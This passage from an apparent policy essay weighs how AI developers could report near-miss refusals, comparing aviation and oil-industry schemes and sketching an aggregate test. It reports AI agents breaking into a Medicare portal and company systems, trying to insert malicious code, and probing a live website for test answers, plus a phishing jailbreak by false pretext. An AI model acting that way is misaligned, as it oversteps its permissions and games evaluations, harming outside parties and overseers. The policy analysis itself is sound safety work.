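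This argument is weak for open models, which anyone can download and measure, but it strongly supports reporting aggregate rates for closed models. It also counts against keeping logs purely internal, because the developer then decides what the public learns and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers will disclose problems promptly. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

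Near misses at different developers may also have the same causes. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that defeated one model also worked on many others. If a user nearly gets one model to write a phishing email by falsely claiming it is for staff training, other developers would want to test that claim on their own models. This favours sharing the details confidentially, because developers can't work out what to fix from an overall rate of 3 percent.

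It is less clear whether near misses without an attacker carry over between models in the same way. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that some do, since ordinary rewording of the xenophobia request made two different models far more likely to answer it.

When a harm could be very large, a report made only after it happens comes too late. Other industries already require earlier reports. Ortega describes a US nuclear operator that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had been out of operation for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

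Gomez and colleagues set three conditions for requiring a report before any harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the route to harm and the harm. A single refusal doesn't meet the second condition, because the user got no harmful answer. A widely used model that answers one in 100 requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon comes much closer to meeting all three. The argument from severity therefore supports individual reports on a few subjects, sent to someone who can act on them.

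### Three proposals from 2025 and 2026

The governance think tank GovAI recommended in September 2026 that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data, fix the failures and share the lessons. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.

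GovAI's examples are agents that broke into other companies' systems or tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Such events leave evidence for investigators. A near-miss refusal looks like any other refusal, so a rule written for such events would not necessarily reveal it.

Ortega's proposal fits refusals better. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

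Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a model can't meaningfully help a non-expert attack the power grid, and cites 500 refusals in 500 tests. If resampling later shows that the model gives real help with one of those requests 1 percent of the time, the claim is weaker and the near miss is reportable. Ortega doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. A developer could settle that in advance by claiming a specific limit, such as fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000 responses.

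Ortega acknowledges that the definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. One suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk."

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the governor of California requested, are more cautious. They recommend starting with a narrowly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes produced so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. Near-miss refusals would probably not qualify at first, but agencies would review the reports they received and widen the criteria if necessary. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and agencies could share anonymised findings with other companies.

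Most of the cost of reporting near-miss refusals comes from looking for them, so one of Bommasani and colleagues' arguments for reporting doesn't apply here. The group expects costs to be low because a company pays only when an adverse event occurs.

### The case against, proposal by proposal

The table rates how much force each objection has against each proposal.

| Objection | Internal logging only | Aggregate rates | Confidential sharing | Public case reports |
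|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases and false alarms | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Numbers aren't comparable | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Reports guide attackers | Weak, unless someone steals the log | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Reports create legal liability | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Developers who measure most look worst | Weak | Strong, if they choose their own tests | Weak | Strong |
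| Developers stop looking or hide the signal | Moderate | Strong, if they choose their own tests | Moderate | Strong |

Reporting every near miss individually would give readers a large number of reports to get through. In the earlier example of one day's refusals, the developer confirmed 171 near misses. At that rate, one model would produce about 62,000 a year. By comparison, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the total for the main confidential reporting system in US aviation at just over two million reports since 1975, or roughly 42,000 a year. Grouping cases by cause or setting a severity threshold would reduce the number of reports. Publishing an aggregate rate would spare readers the individual reports, though the developer would still have to check the flagged cases used to calculate it.

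A failure rate depends heavily on how testers sample the responses, as Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show. Two developers could therefore publish very different rates for the same model, and a reader would conclude that one of them was reckless. This is a decisive objection to publishing whatever rates developers measure. The objection is much weaker if developers use a common test with a fixed number of responses, and it barely applies if a developer compares its own results over time.

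A public report that quotes a request and its compliance probability gives attackers a request to send and a rough idea of how many times they may need to send it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend publishing general information about risks but giving specific weaknesses first to those who can fix them. Computer security works this way, and experience there suggests that secrecy alone is poor protection. But a software company can often patch a hole, whereas Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A developer might cut a compliance probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and attackers could still exploit the weakness, so public case reports should leave out the working request even after the fix.

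A candid report creates a liability risk because it may show what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. If a model helps a criminal, a log entry recording a similar near miss six months earlier would be strong evidence that the developer could have foreseen it. Keeping the log internal doesn't remove the risk, because a court can order a company to hand over its records.

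GovAI and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* both suggest safe harbours as one response. The IAPS paper also suggests a deposit that developers pay on joining a voluntary scheme and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. A safe harbour should protect developers for reporting a weakness, but not for failing to fix it. Otherwise a developer could report a dangerous weakness, leave it unfixed and be better protected in court than before.

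Publishing a count of near misses can penalize developers who test more thoroughly. Suppose two developers have identical models and test the same 1,000 requests, and each response has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. The first developer samples 20 responses per request and finds a harmful answer for about 20 requests. The second samples 3,000 per request and finds one for about 950. If both publish their counts, the second developer looks nearly 50 times worse.

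Regulators can create a similar impression. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, although Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether the company had to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other companies could decide that silence is safer, even though a real break-in is a better reason to investigate than a bad test result.

A rule that covers only the near misses a developer knows about would give developers a reason not to look for others. Companies have adapted to the wording of data-breach reporting rules in a similar way. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that exempted encrypted data from these rules. Companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Developers could also remove the signs of near misses through training, as Google partly did when it accidentally penalized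 written reasoning. Reports should therefore count harmful answers in fresh samples from the model.

### How aviation and the oil industry handle these problems

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports of hazards and near misses from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, deliberately does not run it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), reports go to NASA, which removes anything that could identify anyone involved. NASA stamps the time on the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident.

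Despite this immunity, the FAA can still find a pilot at fault if it hears of a violation from another source. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, sent a report within ten days and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

Wei and Heim treat NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would work for AI. A similar NASA system for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Removing names from reports would also protect them less than it protects pilots, because so few companies build frontier models that an expert could often guess which one a report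 describes.

Refineries and chemical plants use a different scheme, the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, which has four tiers. The examples for the first two tiers come from CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), an industry guide.

| Tier | What it covers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe events, such as a release that kills someone or a fire costing at least $100,000 | Public reporting |
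| 2 | Lesser events, such as a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000 | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stopped short of Tier 1 or 2 | Internal |
| 4 | How well staff maintain the safeguards, such as whether they finish inspections on time | Internal |

A blocked answer fits one Tier 3 item, a demand on a safety system. A near-miss refusal found by resampling is more like another, an inspection result outside accepted limits. By analogy, both belong in an internal log.

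But Tier 3 is kept internal mainly because companies can't be reliably compared on it. According to the American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012), only Tiers 1 and 2 are defined precisely enough to compare companies, and plants differ so much that each needs its own indicators for the other tiers. Chatbots differ less. They all take a request and return a response, so testers could put the same requests to every one of them. If they did, the main reason for keeping the results internal would be much weaker.

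A company can keep near-miss figures internal and still share them with its staff. Under the standard, each site must report all four tiers to its employees and their representatives every year. An AI developer could give its whole safety staff the equivalent figures.

Who writes the definitions also matters. The US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB, had asked the petroleum institute and the steelworkers' union to write the standard together. The union left the committee in protest in August 2009 because it considered the membership unbalanced, and the institute finished the standard without it. A standard written mainly by AI developers would invite the same complaint.

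### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Nobody notices a near-miss refusal until someone measures it, so the number of reports depends on how thoroughly the developer checks for them. Pilots, by contrast, usually know when they have passed too close to another aircraft.

This undermines the incentive that makes ASRS work. Pilots have reason to report violations because the FAA might learn of them anyway, from a controller or from radar, and the report would then protect their licences. A developer that never resamples doesn't have to worry about its near misses being discovered, so immunity gives it little reason to report.

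The same problem affects voluntary public reports. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case from October 2026 in which AI agents under test by the firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that did not exist. Nobody was harmed and no rule required a report, but both organisations published one. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. That incentive is missing for a near-miss refusal, because no other organisation is involved that could publish a report.

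A channel like ASRS could still be useful for individual employees, who could report what they witness, as pilots do. An engineer might, for example, see a manager shelve a bad test result. For the refusals themselves, requiring developers to run a fixed test would work better than requiring them to report whatever they happen to find.

### A minimal aggregate report

No regulator or industry body uses the following design. It is a construction that someone would need to test before relying on it.

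An outside body keeps a secret set of 1,000 harmful requests in ordinary wording, 600 of moderate severity and 400 of high severity, and replaces some of them each year. It leaves out subjects where generating an answer would itself be a crime. The body samples responses from the released model under its normal settings, a judge labels them, and people read every response the judge flags.

The number of responses depends on the compliance probability that the test should rule out, $t$, and on the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, $r$:

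$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r\,t)}$$

If the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers, ruling out a compliance probability of 1 percent takes 332 responses per request, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 3,328. The stricter limit makes sense for high-severity requests.

The report then sorts the requests by the number of confirmed harmful answers. A request with none is cleared, because the test rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a compliance probability at or above the limit. A request with seven or more is judged above the limit with similar confidence, and a request with one to six is left undecided. These results are invented.

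| | Moderate severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600 | 400 |
| Responses per request | 332 | 3,328 |
| Limit on compliance probability | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cleared | 540 (90%) | 372 (93%) |
| Undecided | 42 (7%) | 22 (5.5%) |
| Above the limit | 18 (3%) | 6 (1.5%) |

The headline figure would be the share of requests cleared. This would reward measuring more instead of penalizing it, because a developer that sampled only 20 responses per request couldn't clear any. Alongside the table, the report would give the model version, the settings, the judge's measured error rates and whether the filters were on. It would also give the share of similar harmless requests that the model refused, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

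The whole test takes about 1.5 million responses. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 would produce about 1,500 false flags, which would take about 25 hours to read at a minute each. This workload is large for a university group but small for a company that trains frontier models. The published version could break down the results only by the two severity levels, while the regulator could also see them by subject. Attackers would then learn that six high-severity requests were above the limit but not what they were about.

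The design has several weaknesses. If a request's true probability is exactly at the limit, the test will wrongly clear it about one time in twenty. Testers can measure the judge's catch rate only on harmful answers they already know about, so it may catch fewer than 90 percent in practice. Testing one wording per request would overlook many near misses by input, and the test ignores near misses by process.

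CCPS lists properties of a good safety indicator that suggest how to check the design. Different trained people should get the same result, so two teams should run the test separately on the same model. Pressure for a particular outcome should also not affect the result, which is why the developer should not choose the requests. A third check would be to run the test on a version of the model whose refusals have been deliberately weakened and see whether the cleared share falls.

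### A possible trigger for individual reports

Some near misses are too serious to leave inside a percentage. A developer could have to send a confidential report when three things are true:

- An expert confirms that the harmful answer would give real help towards killing many people.
- Resampling puts the compliance probability above 0.1 percent for an ordinary wording.
- People outside the company can use the model.

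In the invented results, at most six requests would meet this test. If several had the same cause, the developer might send two or three reports. The 0.1 percent limit is a judgement about scale. At that rate, a model that received 5,000 such requests a year would give about five harmful answers before any filter acted. A developer with far more traffic would need a lower limit.

A sudden change could be a second trigger for reporting. For continuing harms spread over many users, Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful signal is an abnormal change in the rate, and the same idea suits refusals. If the number of high-severity requests above the limit rose from 6 to 20 out of 400 after an update, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The developer should then report the change, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

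The reports would go to a body that can't fine the developer. This follows Wei and Heim, who find agreement in the literature that no one should be punished for reporting their own near misses. The body could warn other developers without naming the one that reported, and publish a general account after the problem is fixed. The safe harbour would lapse if the developer missed an agreed deadline for the fix.

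Past cases are a good test of such a trigger, because they can show that sensible-looking criteria miss the kind of case they are meant to catch. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria, which include one for near misses, to ten incidents. Under those criteria, an alleged ricin plot that they class as a near miss did not need an international response.

Regulators also don't have to publish named results immediately. The American Petroleum Institute planned to release only industry totals for 2012, then anonymous company results for 2013, and named results for 2014. A similar schedule would leave time to correct the test before anyone used it to rank AI developers.
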